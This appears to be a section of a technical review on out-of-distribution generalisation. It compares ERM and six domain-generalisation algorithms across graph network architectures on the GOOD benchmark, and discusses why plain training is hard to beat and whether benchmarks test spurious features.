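On graphs, the architecture can make a much larger difference than the algorithm. *Exploring Graph-Transformer Out-of-Distribution Generalization Abilities* (Niv and Rabin, 2025) tested ERM and the six algorithms on three networks under four kinds of shift. Changing the network raised ERM's average accuracy in new domains from 46% to 86%. The largest average gain from an algorithm was less than 7 points, for CORAL on the weakest network. However, part of the 40-point gap comes from a weak baseline, and other graph studies have found much smaller differences between architectures.

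### Message passing, attention and the GPS layer

A graph consists of nodes and the edges between them. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the chemical bonds are edges. In graph classification, a network predicts one label for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule inhibits HIV. It typically updates each node's features layer by layer, averages them over all the nodes and passes the result to a classifier. The six algorithms need only the network's losses, gradients or features, so they can run on any such network.

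In message passing, each node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds them up and passes the sum through a small neural network. In its simplest form, a node with the value 2 and neighbours with the values 1 and 4 gets the sum 7. Information travels one edge per layer, so after three layers a node's features depend only on nodes up to three edges away. Adding many layers can make all the nodes' features too similar, or squeeze information from too many distant nodes into one short list of numbers. The variant vGIN adds a virtual node linked to every other node, creating a shortcut across the graph.

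With global attention, each node takes a weighted average over all nodes, and the network learns how to set the weights. Plain attention ignores the edges, as *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks* (2024) points out, so graph transformers usually add encodings of the graph's structure to the node features.

One such encoding gives the probability that a random walk returns to its starting node after one step, two steps and so on. In a graph shaped like a house, with a square for the walls and a triangle for the roof, a walk from the tip of the roof can return in exactly three steps by going round the triangle in either direction, with a probability of 2 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. On a simple chain of nodes, the probability is zero, so the encoding contains information about the triangle before the network is trained.

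Rampášek, Galkin and colleagues (2022), in *Recipe for a General, Powerful, Scalable Graph Transformer*, combined both kinds of update in the GPS layer. Leaving out some technical details, it computes

$$X_{\text{new}} = \text{MLP}\big(\text{MessagePassing}(X, A) + \text{Attention}(X)\big)$$

Here $X$ contains the node features, $A$ lists the edges and MLP is a small two-layer network. The layer runs message passing and attention in parallel and adds their outputs.

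Ordinary message-passing networks cannot distinguish certain graphs, however long they train. Rampášek and colleagues show that encodings can overcome this limit. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) proves that the GPS framework has the same limit without encodings, so its extra power to distinguish graphs must come from the encodings rather than from attention.

### The GOOD benchmark

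The test data come from a benchmark by Gui, Li and colleagues (2022), in *GOOD*. It has 11 datasets, with separate versions for covariate shift and concept shift. Niv and Rabin used four of the covariate shifts:

- **Coloured digits:** Each graph represents an MNIST digit, with small patches of the image as nodes. Training uses five colours and the test uses a new one. Unlike in Coloured MNIST, colour is unrelated to the label, and there are ten classes.
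- **Motif, new base:** Each graph joins a small motif (a house, a cycle or a crane) to a larger base graph, and the label is the motif. The bases are wheels, trees and ladders in training and paths in the test.
- **Motif, new size:** The graphs are small in training and large in the test.
- **Sentence length:** Each graph is the grammar tree of a sentence, with words as nodes, and the task is to decide whether the sentence is positive or negative. According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the training graphs have 1 to 7 nodes and the test graphs 15 to 56.

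Gui and colleagues used the same backbone for every algorithm on each dataset, except that mixup had a modified network. The backbone was vGIN for most graph tasks but plain GIN for the motifs, because the virtual node did not help there. With models selected on in-distribution data, ERM averaged 56.5% over these four shifts. CORAL did best with 57.1% and DANN worst with 55.5%, so none of the six differed from ERM by more than a point.

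GOOD's *Leaderboard* gives later results from a wider hyperparameter search, with ten runs per setting. On the coloured digits, ERM and the six algorithms all scored between 27.7% and 29.5%. On motifs with a new base, scores ranged from 51.5% for DANN to 69.7% for mixup, but the standard deviation between runs was as high as 11 points. Neither set of results shows whether a different backbone would change the comparison.

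### Seven training methods on three backbones

Niv and Rabin compared three networks: vGIN; MHA, which used only global attention; and GPS, which combined GIN with the same kind of attention. MHA and GPS also used random-walk encodings. For each task, the networks had similar numbers of weights, between 2.7 and 4.3 million.

They followed GOOD's tuning procedure, which tries three to eight values for each algorithm's one or two special settings, and selected models on in-distribution data. The results are averages of four runs. The table shows mean accuracy in the new domains over the four shifts, calculated from their results for each dataset:

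| Algorithm | vGIN | MHA | GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 45.7 | 70.6 | 86.1 |
| IRM | 45.4 | 70.7 | 86.1 |
| V-REx | 40.8 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | 46.3 | 74.4 | 83.5 |
| DANN | 50.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |
| CORAL | 52.3 | 72.8 | 83.9 |
| Mixup | 46.2 | 69.6 | 74.0 |

GPS scores highest and vGIN lowest with every algorithm. On vGIN, CORAL gains 6.6 points over ERM and DANN gains 4.3. On GPS, both score lower than ERM, and IRM matches it. An algorithm that improves a weak network can therefore fail to help a stronger one, or lower its score.

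V-REx has the lowest average on vGIN and MHA and the second lowest on GPS, but this may reflect poor training rather than a flaw in its objective. On motifs with a new base, its accuracy on familiar graphs was also 7 to 16 points below ERM's. In the original GOOD results, V-REx matched ERM on familiar graphs in this task, so a better penalty weight or schedule might have avoided the problem.

### Exceptions by dataset

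The next table compares ERM with the best of the six algorithms on each dataset. Choosing the best algorithm by its test score biases the comparison in favour of the six, as oracle selection does.

| Shift | vGIN: ERM | vGIN: best of six | MHA: ERM | MHA: best of six | GPS: ERM | GPS: best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new colour | 28.7 | 29.9 (DANN) | 23.4 | 41.1 (CORAL) | 87.0 | 89.3 (IRM) |
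| Motif, new size | 37.2 | 54.2 (CORAL) | 88.3 | 89.7 (GroupDRO) | 84.2 | 82.9 (IRM) |
| Motif, new base | 47.2 | 58.7 (DANN) | 92.5 | 92.8 (GroupDRO) | 92.2 | 92.2 (IRM) |
| Longer sentences | 69.6 | 77.6 (DANN) | 78.2 | 79.5 (DANN) | 80.9 | 81.1 (CORAL) |

On vGIN, the algorithms bring large gains on three of the four datasets. On GPS, the only gain of more than a point is IRM's 2.2 points on the coloured digits. MHA beats GPS by about four points on larger motifs when both use ERM, so GPS is not always the best backbone.

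MHA's results on the digits are hard to interpret, because ERM reached only 46.4% even on familiar colours. The network had not learned to recognise digits well, so its low score on a new colour is only partly due to the shift. CORAL's gain of 17.7 points there still leaves it below 50%. Without the digits dataset, GroupDRO's lead over ERM on MHA shrinks from 3.8 points to about 0.5.

Choosing by in-distribution accuracy could have led to the wrong algorithm on the digits and the wrong network on the sentences. Of all the combinations tested on the digits, GPS with mixup was the most accurate on familiar colours, at 92.8%, but it scored only 56.4% on the new colour, about 31 points below GPS with ERM. On sentences of familiar length, vGIN with ERM beat GPS with ERM by 3.3 points, but it was 11.3 points worse on longer ones.

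### Do better features explain the results?

Niv and Rabin also examined the features just before the classifier, using two measures. The first, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares features of test graphs from familiar domains with those from the new domain. It starts from a similarity score for each pair of graphs, which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

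$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{mean similarity within familiar} + \text{mean similarity within new} - 2 \times \text{mean similarity between them}$$

If all three means are 0.6, the result is 0, as expected when the features match. If the mean similarity between the two sets is only 0.4, the result is 0.4.

The Silhouette score measures how well the features separate the classes across both sets. For one graph, let $a$ be its average distance to other graphs of its own class, and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other class. The score is

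$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

With $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, it is 0.6. A negative score means that the graph lies closer to another class than to its own. The table shows some cases in which an algorithm changed the features noticeably:

| Backbone and shift | Algorithm | MMD² (lower is better) | Silhouette (higher is better) | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vGIN, larger motifs | ERM | 0.353 | −0.011 | 37.2 |
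| vGIN, larger motifs | CORAL | 0.166 | 0.056 | 54.2 |
| MHA, new colour | ERM | 0.203 | −0.053 | 23.4 |
| MHA, new colour | DANN | 0.038 | −0.109 | 22.7 |
| GPS, new colour | ERM | 0.005 | 0.197 | 87.0 |
| GPS, new colour | DANN | 0.001 | −0.070 | 82.7 |
| GPS, new colour | IRM | 0.001 | 0.216 | 89.3 |

CORAL worked as intended on the larger motifs, where it halved the discrepancy between domains and raised accuracy by 17 points. On the digits, DANN also brought the domains closer, but it made the classes harder to separate and did not improve accuracy. Zhao and colleagues identified this danger of matching features in theory.

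GPS features were already well matched under ERM, so CORAL and DANN had little to correct. On the digits, IRM reached the same low discrepancy as DANN without trying to match features. Both measures require data from the new domain, and the Silhouette score also requires its labels, so they can help explain a result but can't be used to choose a model in advance.

### How much of the gap is due to the architecture?

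Niv and Rabin's vGIN did much worse than the networks in the original benchmark. The table compares ERM's accuracy in both studies, with selection on in-distribution data:

| Shift | Niv and Rabin: vGIN | Gui and colleagues | Niv and Rabin: GPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, new colour | 28.7 | 26.9 (vGIN) | 87.0 |
| Motif, new size | 37.2 | 51.3 (GIN) | 84.2 |
| Motif, new base | 47.2 | 70.0 (GIN) | 92.2 |
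| Longer sentences | 69.6 | 77.8 (vGIN) | 80.9 |
| **Average** | **45.7** | **56.5** | **86.1** |

GPS's average lead falls from 40 points to about 30 when measured against the original benchmark's scores. On the sentence task, the only one of the four built from real data without artificial changes, the lead falls from 11 points to 3. Mixup scored 80.2% on that task in the original benchmark, within a point of GPS with ERM.

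The stronger baseline also casts doubt on the gains from CORAL and DANN. CORAL raised vGIN to 54.2% on larger motifs, only about three points above plain GIN with ERM in the original study. DANN raised vGIN to 77.6% on longer sentences, but the original vGIN reached 77.8% with ERM. The algorithms may therefore have compensated for problems in this vGIN setup. When Gui and colleagues ran CORAL on their own networks, it never gained more than 1.5 points over ERM on these four shifts.

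The encodings further complicate the comparison between backbones. They are MHA's only information about the edges, so its 92.5% on motifs with a new base must depend on them. A random-walk encoding can directly reveal the triangle in a house, which is part of what the network has to recognise. Niv and Rabin did not report results for vGIN with the same encodings, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of attention from that of the extra input. GPS also had more than twice as many layers as vGIN, but a similar number of weights.

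A more carefully tuned vGIN might also have narrowed the gap. *Can Classic GNNs Be Strong Baselines for Graph-level Tasks?* (2025) cites evidence that older message-passing networks can match or beat leading graph transformers at classifying individual nodes.

Niv and Rabin report no standard deviations, so the smaller differences are hard to judge. If the standard deviation across runs were 10 points, as it was for some results on the GOOD leaderboard, the difference between two averages of four runs would have a standard error of about 7 points. CORAL's 7-point gain on vGIN for motifs with a new base could then easily be due to chance, but the gap between vGIN and GPS is much too large for that.

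The averages in the paper's text also differ slightly from those in its table. For GPS, the text gives 86.6%, while the table gives 86.1% with ERM. For vGIN, the text gives 55.6%, close to the 55.1% obtained by taking the better of CORAL and DANN on each dataset, and well above the 45.7% for ERM. The discrepancies are too small to affect the ranking.

#### Concept shift

All four tests involve covariate shift, so they are poorly suited to measuring the main intended advantage of IRM and V-REx. GOOD includes concept-shift versions of the same datasets, but Niv and Rabin did not use them.

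Gui and colleagues compared two ways of selecting models, though only with their original backbones. In the sentence task, they made sentence length predict the label in training but not at test time. IRM scored 77.5% and ERM 72.4% when they selected models on a validation set with a different shift. When they selected on in-distribution data, IRM scored 66.6% and ERM 67.3%. IRM's advantage therefore depended on how they selected the models, as it did on Coloured MNIST.

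*Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023) criticises GOOD's division of shifts into two kinds, arguing that the benchmark can create them properly only in synthetic graphs or by adding artificial features to real ones. Large differences between backbones on motifs and coloured digits may therefore not carry over to real graphs.

### Other graph studies

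Attention has also improved accuracy at classifying individual nodes, but by much less. In *Investigating Out-of-Distribution Generalization of GNNs*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed averaging over neighbours in a standard network with learned attention weights. Accuracy in new domains rose on 10 of 11 GOOD datasets, always by less than three points, and the gain was statistically significant on seven. This attention covers only a node's neighbours, so the result does not directly test the global attention in MHA and GPS.

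Guo and colleagues then designed a new backbone that combines attention with other changes. It had the highest accuracy on 9 of the 11 datasets with ERM and on 9 with IRM. This agrees with Niv and Rabin's finding that a good graph backbone tends to stay good when the algorithm changes.

In scientific data, the algorithm sometimes matters more. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GeSS*, tested networks on three-dimensional data, including simulated particle collisions in which the task is to detect a particular kind of decay. One shift increased the number of background collisions from 10 to 50. Another introduced a new kind of decay whose particles follow more tightly curved tracks. The table shows ERM's accuracy on two networks, EGNN and DGCNN, and each algorithm's gain or loss in percentage points:

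| Algorithm | More background: EGNN | More background: DGCNN | New decay: EGNN | New decay: DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (accuracy) | 87.7 | 86.6 | 70.7 | 69.0 |
| V-REx | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| GroupDRO | −4.6 | −7.2 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| Mixup | +1.8 | −0.6 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| DANN | −0.5 | −1.6 | +6.6 | +6.4 |
| CORAL | −0.7 | −2.0 | +0.9 | −0.1 |

With ERM, the two networks differ by less than two points on either shift, while DANN gains more than six points on the new decay with both networks. The effect of an algorithm depends more on the shift than on the network. However, both networks use message passing, so they differ less from each other than vGIN and GPS do. DANN and CORAL also had unlabelled data from the test domain, so their results test domain adaptation rather than domain generalisation.

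Zou and colleagues attribute GroupDRO's mixed results to the choice of groups. For the new decay, the groups differed in the kind of decay, which resembled the change at test time. For the background shift, they differed in the number of detected points per collision, which only roughly represented the change in background.

Later work also gives mixed evidence on whether graph transformers generalise well. In *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026), a graph transformer learned to find minimum spanning trees, the sets of edges with the lowest total weight that connect all of a graph's nodes. After training on 16-node graphs, it reached an F1 score of about 0.96 on 64-node graphs. This fits the strong results of MHA and GPS on larger motifs.

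*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained small transformers on random graphs to predict which pairs of nodes are connected by a path. The transformers were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but their score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains or two tightly connected clusters. Adding layers and searching extensively over hyperparameters did not solve the problem. The measure is strict, since a 20-node graph counts as wrong if any of its 400 entries is wrong.

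*VecFormer* (2026) attributes poor generalisation on new domains to attention between individual nodes. Its model compresses node features and graph structure into learned tokens, then applies attention to those tokens. The paper reports higher node-classification accuracy than existing graph transformers, which suggests that the form of attention matters, as well as whether a model uses it.

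## Why is plain training so hard to beat?

The reasons vary by dataset. On many image benchmarks, ERM already learns features that work in the new domain, and relying on the shortcuts that the other algorithms are meant to remove rarely hurts test accuracy. Large networks can also fit all their training data, which leaves the special objectives with little effect. In some tasks the right label depends on the domain, so any model that ignores the domain at test time will make mistakes.

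### Features or last layer?

An error in a new domain can come from the featuriser or from the last layer. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, separate the two by measuring four error rates with the same featuriser:

1. The network's error in the training domains.
2. The error in the new domain with a fresh last layer, trained on labelled data from that domain alone.
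3. The error in the new domain with a fresh last layer, trained on all the domains together.
4. The error in the new domain with the network's original last layer.

Suppose these rates are 2%, 5%, 9% and 25%. The first 2 points come from underfitting the training data. Another 3 come from features that separate the classes less well in the new domain, and 4 more arise because no single last layer suits every domain. The remaining 16 points arise because training produced a poor last layer when a better one existed.

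In *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022) ran a similar test on DomainBed datasets. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, froze its features and trained a new last layer on data from every domain, including the test domain. Accuracy on separate test images was roughly 10 to 15 points higher than with the best methods that had no test-domain data. Training the whole network on all the domains rarely did much better, although it led by about 5 points in a few cases. Retraining the last layer worked much less well on pretrained features that ERM had not fine-tuned, so the number of features alone does not explain the result.

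If the last layer is the weak point, the special algorithms should do better when they train only that layer. The table shows average accuracy on ERM's frozen features, without any test-domain data:

| Method for the last layer | Office-Home | VLCS | PACS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 77.9 | 83.9 | 40.1 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 77.6 | 84.1 | 42.0 |
| GroupDRO | 67.3 | 78.1 | 84.1 | 40.2 |
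| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 78.1 | 84.0 | 41.9 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 77.7 | 84.9 | 42.4 |

IRM trailed ERM by 7 points on DomainNet when it trained the whole network in DomainBed, but here it leads by about 2. This lead probably doesn't come from invariance. Reweighted ERM, which only corrects for differences in domain size, gains as much, and Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM's accuracy tended to fall as they raised the weight of its invariance penalty.

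The paper's own method, domain-adjusted regression (DARE), rescales each domain's features to have the same covariance and requires the last layer to give all classes equal probability at each domain's average features. CORAL also matches covariances, but by changing the featuriser, which can destroy useful information. DARE gains 3.2 points over ERM on Office-Home and nothing on VLCS, far less than the 10 to 15 points available with test-domain data. A good last layer may exist, but it is much harder to find without that data.

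#### Tissue scans and coloured digits

ERM's features are not good enough everywhere. On the tissue scans of Camelyon17, Galstyan and colleagues found that the largest part of the error in the better models came from features that did not separate tumour from healthy tissue at an unseen hospital. Even with ERM, features from different hospitals became harder to tell apart as training went on, which is the effect DANN and CORAL are designed to produce. The separation of the classes at the unseen hospital also became erratic.

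Galstyan and colleagues then froze a ResNet-50 that had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and trained only its last layer:

| Training | Error at the test hospital |
|---|---|
| ERM, whole network from random weights | 28.7% |
| ERM, frozen features | 7.7% |
| ERM, frozen features, no weight penalty | 7.0% |
| GroupDRO, frozen features | 7.8% |
| IRM, frozen features | 8.1% |
| Estimated best possible with the frozen features | 6.2% |

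The model in the first row had a different architecture and was not pretrained, so freezing alone does not explain the 21-point drop. With the frozen features, ERM was within 1.5 points of the estimated best, and neither GroupDRO nor IRM closed that gap.

Coloured digits gave the opposite pattern. In this version, each domain paints each digit in its own random colour. ERM, CORAL, DANN, IRM and GroupDRO all fitted the training domains, and their features separated the digits within the new domain too. Yet the error there was usually above 80%, because the original last layer did not suit the new domain or no shared last layer existed. The features matched across the training domains but not in the new one, a risk for any method that can match only the domains it has. (Galstyan and colleagues did not test V-REx or mixup.)

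### What remains once a network fits its data

When a network memorises its training data, the losses that GroupDRO, V-REx and IRM use fall almost to zero. The table compares the colour rule on Coloured MNIST with a network that has memorised the training labels and assigns them probabilities of 99.9% in one domain and 99.95% in the other.

| Quantity | Formula | Colour rule | Memorised labels |
|---|---|---|---|
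| Risks in the two domains | $R_e$ | 0.509 and 0.336 | 0.0010 and 0.0005 |
| GroupDRO weights after one update from 0.5 each, η = 0.1 | $q_e \propto q_e\,e^{\eta R_e}$ | 0.504 and 0.496 | 0.50001 and 0.49999 |
| V-REx weights, β = 100 | $1+\frac{2\beta}{m}(R_e-\bar R)$ | 9.7 and −7.7 | 1.03 and 0.97 |
| Average IRM penalty | $\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\varphi)\big|_{w=1}\right)^2$ | 0.0075 | 0.00003 |

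After memorisation, V-REx trains almost exactly like ERM. The IRM penalty can still fall a little further, but the network can lower it by becoming more confident in the memorised labels, without changing which features it uses.

GroupDRO may still have unequal weights from earlier in training. Zhai, Dan and colleagues prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) that in some models these weights do not affect the final result. Their argument is easiest to follow for linear regression with more input features than examples.

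Suppose a model has three coefficients, all starting at zero, and is trained on two examples. Example A has inputs (1, 0, 1) and label 1, and example B has inputs (0, 1, 1) and label −1. Each gradient step adds multiples of A's and B's inputs to the coefficients. The weights on the examples change the size of these multiples, but the coefficients remain a combination of A and B. The only combination that fits both labels is A − B, which is (1, −1, 0). Other solutions exist, such as (0, −2, 1), but gradient descent starting from zero cannot reach them, whatever the weights.

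Zhai and colleagues checked this on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed reweighting and GroupDRO all converged to the same linear model. They still did so with a weak L2 penalty, but a penalty 100 times stronger kept the training loss above zero and led the three methods to different models.

The result extends to very wide networks trained with squared error. If an L2 penalty still allows the training loss to fall below $\varepsilon$, the outputs differ from ERM's by at most a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Regularisation therefore has to worsen the training fit substantially before reweighting can matter, which agrees with GroupDRO's results on CelebA.

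The theorems assume that training continues indefinitely and that every example keeps some weight. They do not cover IRM or V-REx, whose weights can be negative. They also do not describe ordinary networks exactly, because GroupDRO beat ERM by 17 points on Waterbirds even though both fitted the training data perfectly. Memorisation cannot fully explain the benchmark results either, because early stopping prevents it but, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge, has not produced significant gains over ERM in real applications.

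In their theory, the final model depends on the training examples and the initial parameters, but not on how much weight each example gets during training. This fits the evidence that pretraining and data augmentation often help more than a new objective. Another option is to change the loss, for instance by requiring a wider margin on small groups.

### When the ERM predictor is already invariant

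Under pure covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor, because the whole input already has a stable link to the label. Ahuja and colleagues calculate how much data each method needs to get there. For a finite set of candidate predictors $\mathcal{H}$, these sample sizes are sufficient:

$$n_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

$$n_{\text{IRM}} = \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta},\; \frac{16L'^4}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

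$\nu$ is the acceptable excess risk, $\delta$ is the probability of failure, and $\varepsilon$ is how far IRM may violate its constraint. $L$ and $L'$ are upper limits on the loss and its gradient. With a million candidates and a 5% chance of failure, IRM's first term is only 4% larger than ERM's requirement. The second term can dominate if $\varepsilon$ is very small, so a strict constraint may need much more data and bring no benefit.

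IRM has an advantage over plain training when a spurious feature is caused by the label or shares a hidden cause with it. In these cases, IRM gets close to the right predictor for linear and polynomial models with enough varied domains, but halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ quadruples the data it needs.

Ahuja and colleagues compared IRM with plain training (ERM) on four versions of Coloured MNIST, using 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, the label depends only on the digit, and colour becomes misleading because the training data over-represents certain pairs of digit and colour. Neither method was clearly better on that version. IRM did better on the other three, but when a hidden common cause linked colour and label, its error was still 45%, compared with 70% for ERM and 50% for guessing.

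Sample size can also matter when colour is misleading. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested IRM and ERM on another version of Coloured MNIST. In the new domain, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69% with 500 training images, and 91% and 90% with 2,000. Both gaps between the methods are about as large as the variation between runs, whereas the extra data raised each method's score by about 20 points. The paper argues that spurious signals are easier to remove when they are simple and change sharply between domains, as colour does, than when they are complex and subtle, as in most of DomainBed.

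Covariate shift is a better explanation of why IRM has no advantage than of why ERM works. The theorem assumes that every domain covers all possible inputs. Photographs and sketches barely overlap, so a model can learn the right rule for photographs and still fail on sketches.

### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

Models with higher accuracy on the training domains also tend to have higher accuracy on new ones, a pattern researchers call "accuracy on the line". This is surprising if spurious features matter, because relying on them should raise accuracy on the training domains and lower it elsewhere.

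Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude that many benchmarks do not test for reliance on spurious features. A valid test needs a shift that makes the spurious feature harmful. According to a related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, one sufficient condition for such a shift is that the spurious link reverses in the new domain or becomes much weaker relative to the noise.

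Coloured MNIST shows why a mild change is not enough. The shape rule is right 75% of the time, so if colour were right 80% of the time in the test domain, the colour shortcut would still score higher. The shape rule wins only when colour is right less than 75% of the time, as it is in the actual test domain.

The training domains also matter. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Coloured MNIST. When colour correlated with the label in the same direction in the added domain as in the ordinary domains, the algorithms still did far worse in the reversed domain than in the others. When the added domain was also reversed, this gap almost disappeared. A benchmark can therefore stop being difficult if the training data already shows that the shortcut is unreliable.

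The later version of *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading datasets and finds accuracy on the line in most of them. It recommends looking for natural events, such as a pandemic, that break a correlation.

An average score can hide failures. If a better model gains 6 points on half of the test images and loses 2 on the other half, its average still rises by 2 points. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard benchmarks for such subsets and found some that contained over half of the test data, in which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. Some existing benchmarks may therefore contain a valid test, even if their average score does not show it. But because the method searches for subsets with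 this pattern, the results do not show how often the pattern would matter in practice.

The absence of accuracy on the line does not prove that a benchmark is valid either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative.

Whether mild benchmarks are a flaw is also debatable. If correlations rarely reverse in an application, ERM's high score is a fair guide to its performance there. Salaudeen replies in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that some critical uses need protection from spurious correlations, and that standard training on very large datasets does not guarantee it.

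### When the right label depends on the domain

All six algorithms produce models that predict from the input alone, which limits them under concept shift, for example when two people disagree about whether a sentence is positive. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* proves a minimum benefit from telling the model something about the domain. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels once the domain information is known. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the best predictions for two randomly drawn domains differ on the same input. Then the best possible error rate falls by at least

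$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}$$

Suppose two equally common groups of readers disagree on 40% of sentences, and each group's usual answer is right for 90% of its members. The gap $\gamma$ is 0.8, and two random readers belong to different groups half the time, so $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the guaranteed benefit is 8 percentage points. The actual benefit is 16 points, because a model without the reader's group as an input is right only 50% of the time on the disputed sentences, instead of 90%.

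The researchers tested this on sentences that 1,481 annotators had rated from very negative to very positive. ERM scored 49.1%, GroupDRO 49.1%, CORAL 48.4% and IRM 48.1%. They then gave ERM a profile of each annotator, including age, education and politics:

| Model | Without profile | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, all layers trained | 49.1% | 90.5% |
| Frozen DistilBERT features, small neural network | 55.1% | 78.5% |
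| Frozen DistilBERT features, linear classifier | 45.9% | 46.4% |

The linear classifier gains almost nothing, probably because it can only shift an annotator's ratings by the same amount for every sentence. It cannot learn that two people read a particular sentence differently. A profile with twelve fields can come close to identifying a person, so if the same annotators labelled both the training and test data, part of the largest gain could come from recognising individuals.

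On Amazon reviews, adding 20 other reviews by the same customer raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%, a gain about as large as the variation in ERM's score.

Missing domain information cannot explain the ties on PACS, where a dog has the same label in every style. If one rule is best in all domains, domain information cannot reduce the lowest possible error. Knowing the domain can still help a model too simple to learn that rule, which is consistent with the small gains from style descriptions on smaller backbones.

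### How to separate the explanations

Several of these explanations can hold at once. For example, memorisation can make V-REx behave like ERM, which does little harm if ERM's features are good. A benchmark may also combine covariate shift with accuracy on the line. But two explanations can't both hold on the same dataset if one requires a single rule to be best in every domain, or the features to separate the classes in the new domain, and the other requires the opposite.

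Five experiments could help to tell the explanations apart:

| Experiment | How to interpret the result |
|---|---|
| Measure the four error rates for all six algorithms across DomainBed | A large final increase points to the last layer, and a large increase at the second step points to the features |
| Compare the algorithms at the same training loss, well above zero | If some now beat ERM, memorisation was hiding their advantage |
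| Add more data from the same training domains | If ERM still relies on the spurious feature, lack of data was not the cause |
| Keep the training data fixed and gradually reverse a spurious link in the test domain | If an algorithm wins only after a strong change, milder benchmarks could not have shown its advantage |
| Give a flexible model a description of each domain | A large gain suggests that the right label depends on the domain |

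Each of these experiments needs to hold constant what the others vary. A larger training set is also harder to memorise, so a study of sample size should compare models at the same training loss. Otherwise, it would be unclear whether an improvement in IRM or V-REx came from better estimates of the domains' risks or from less memorisation.
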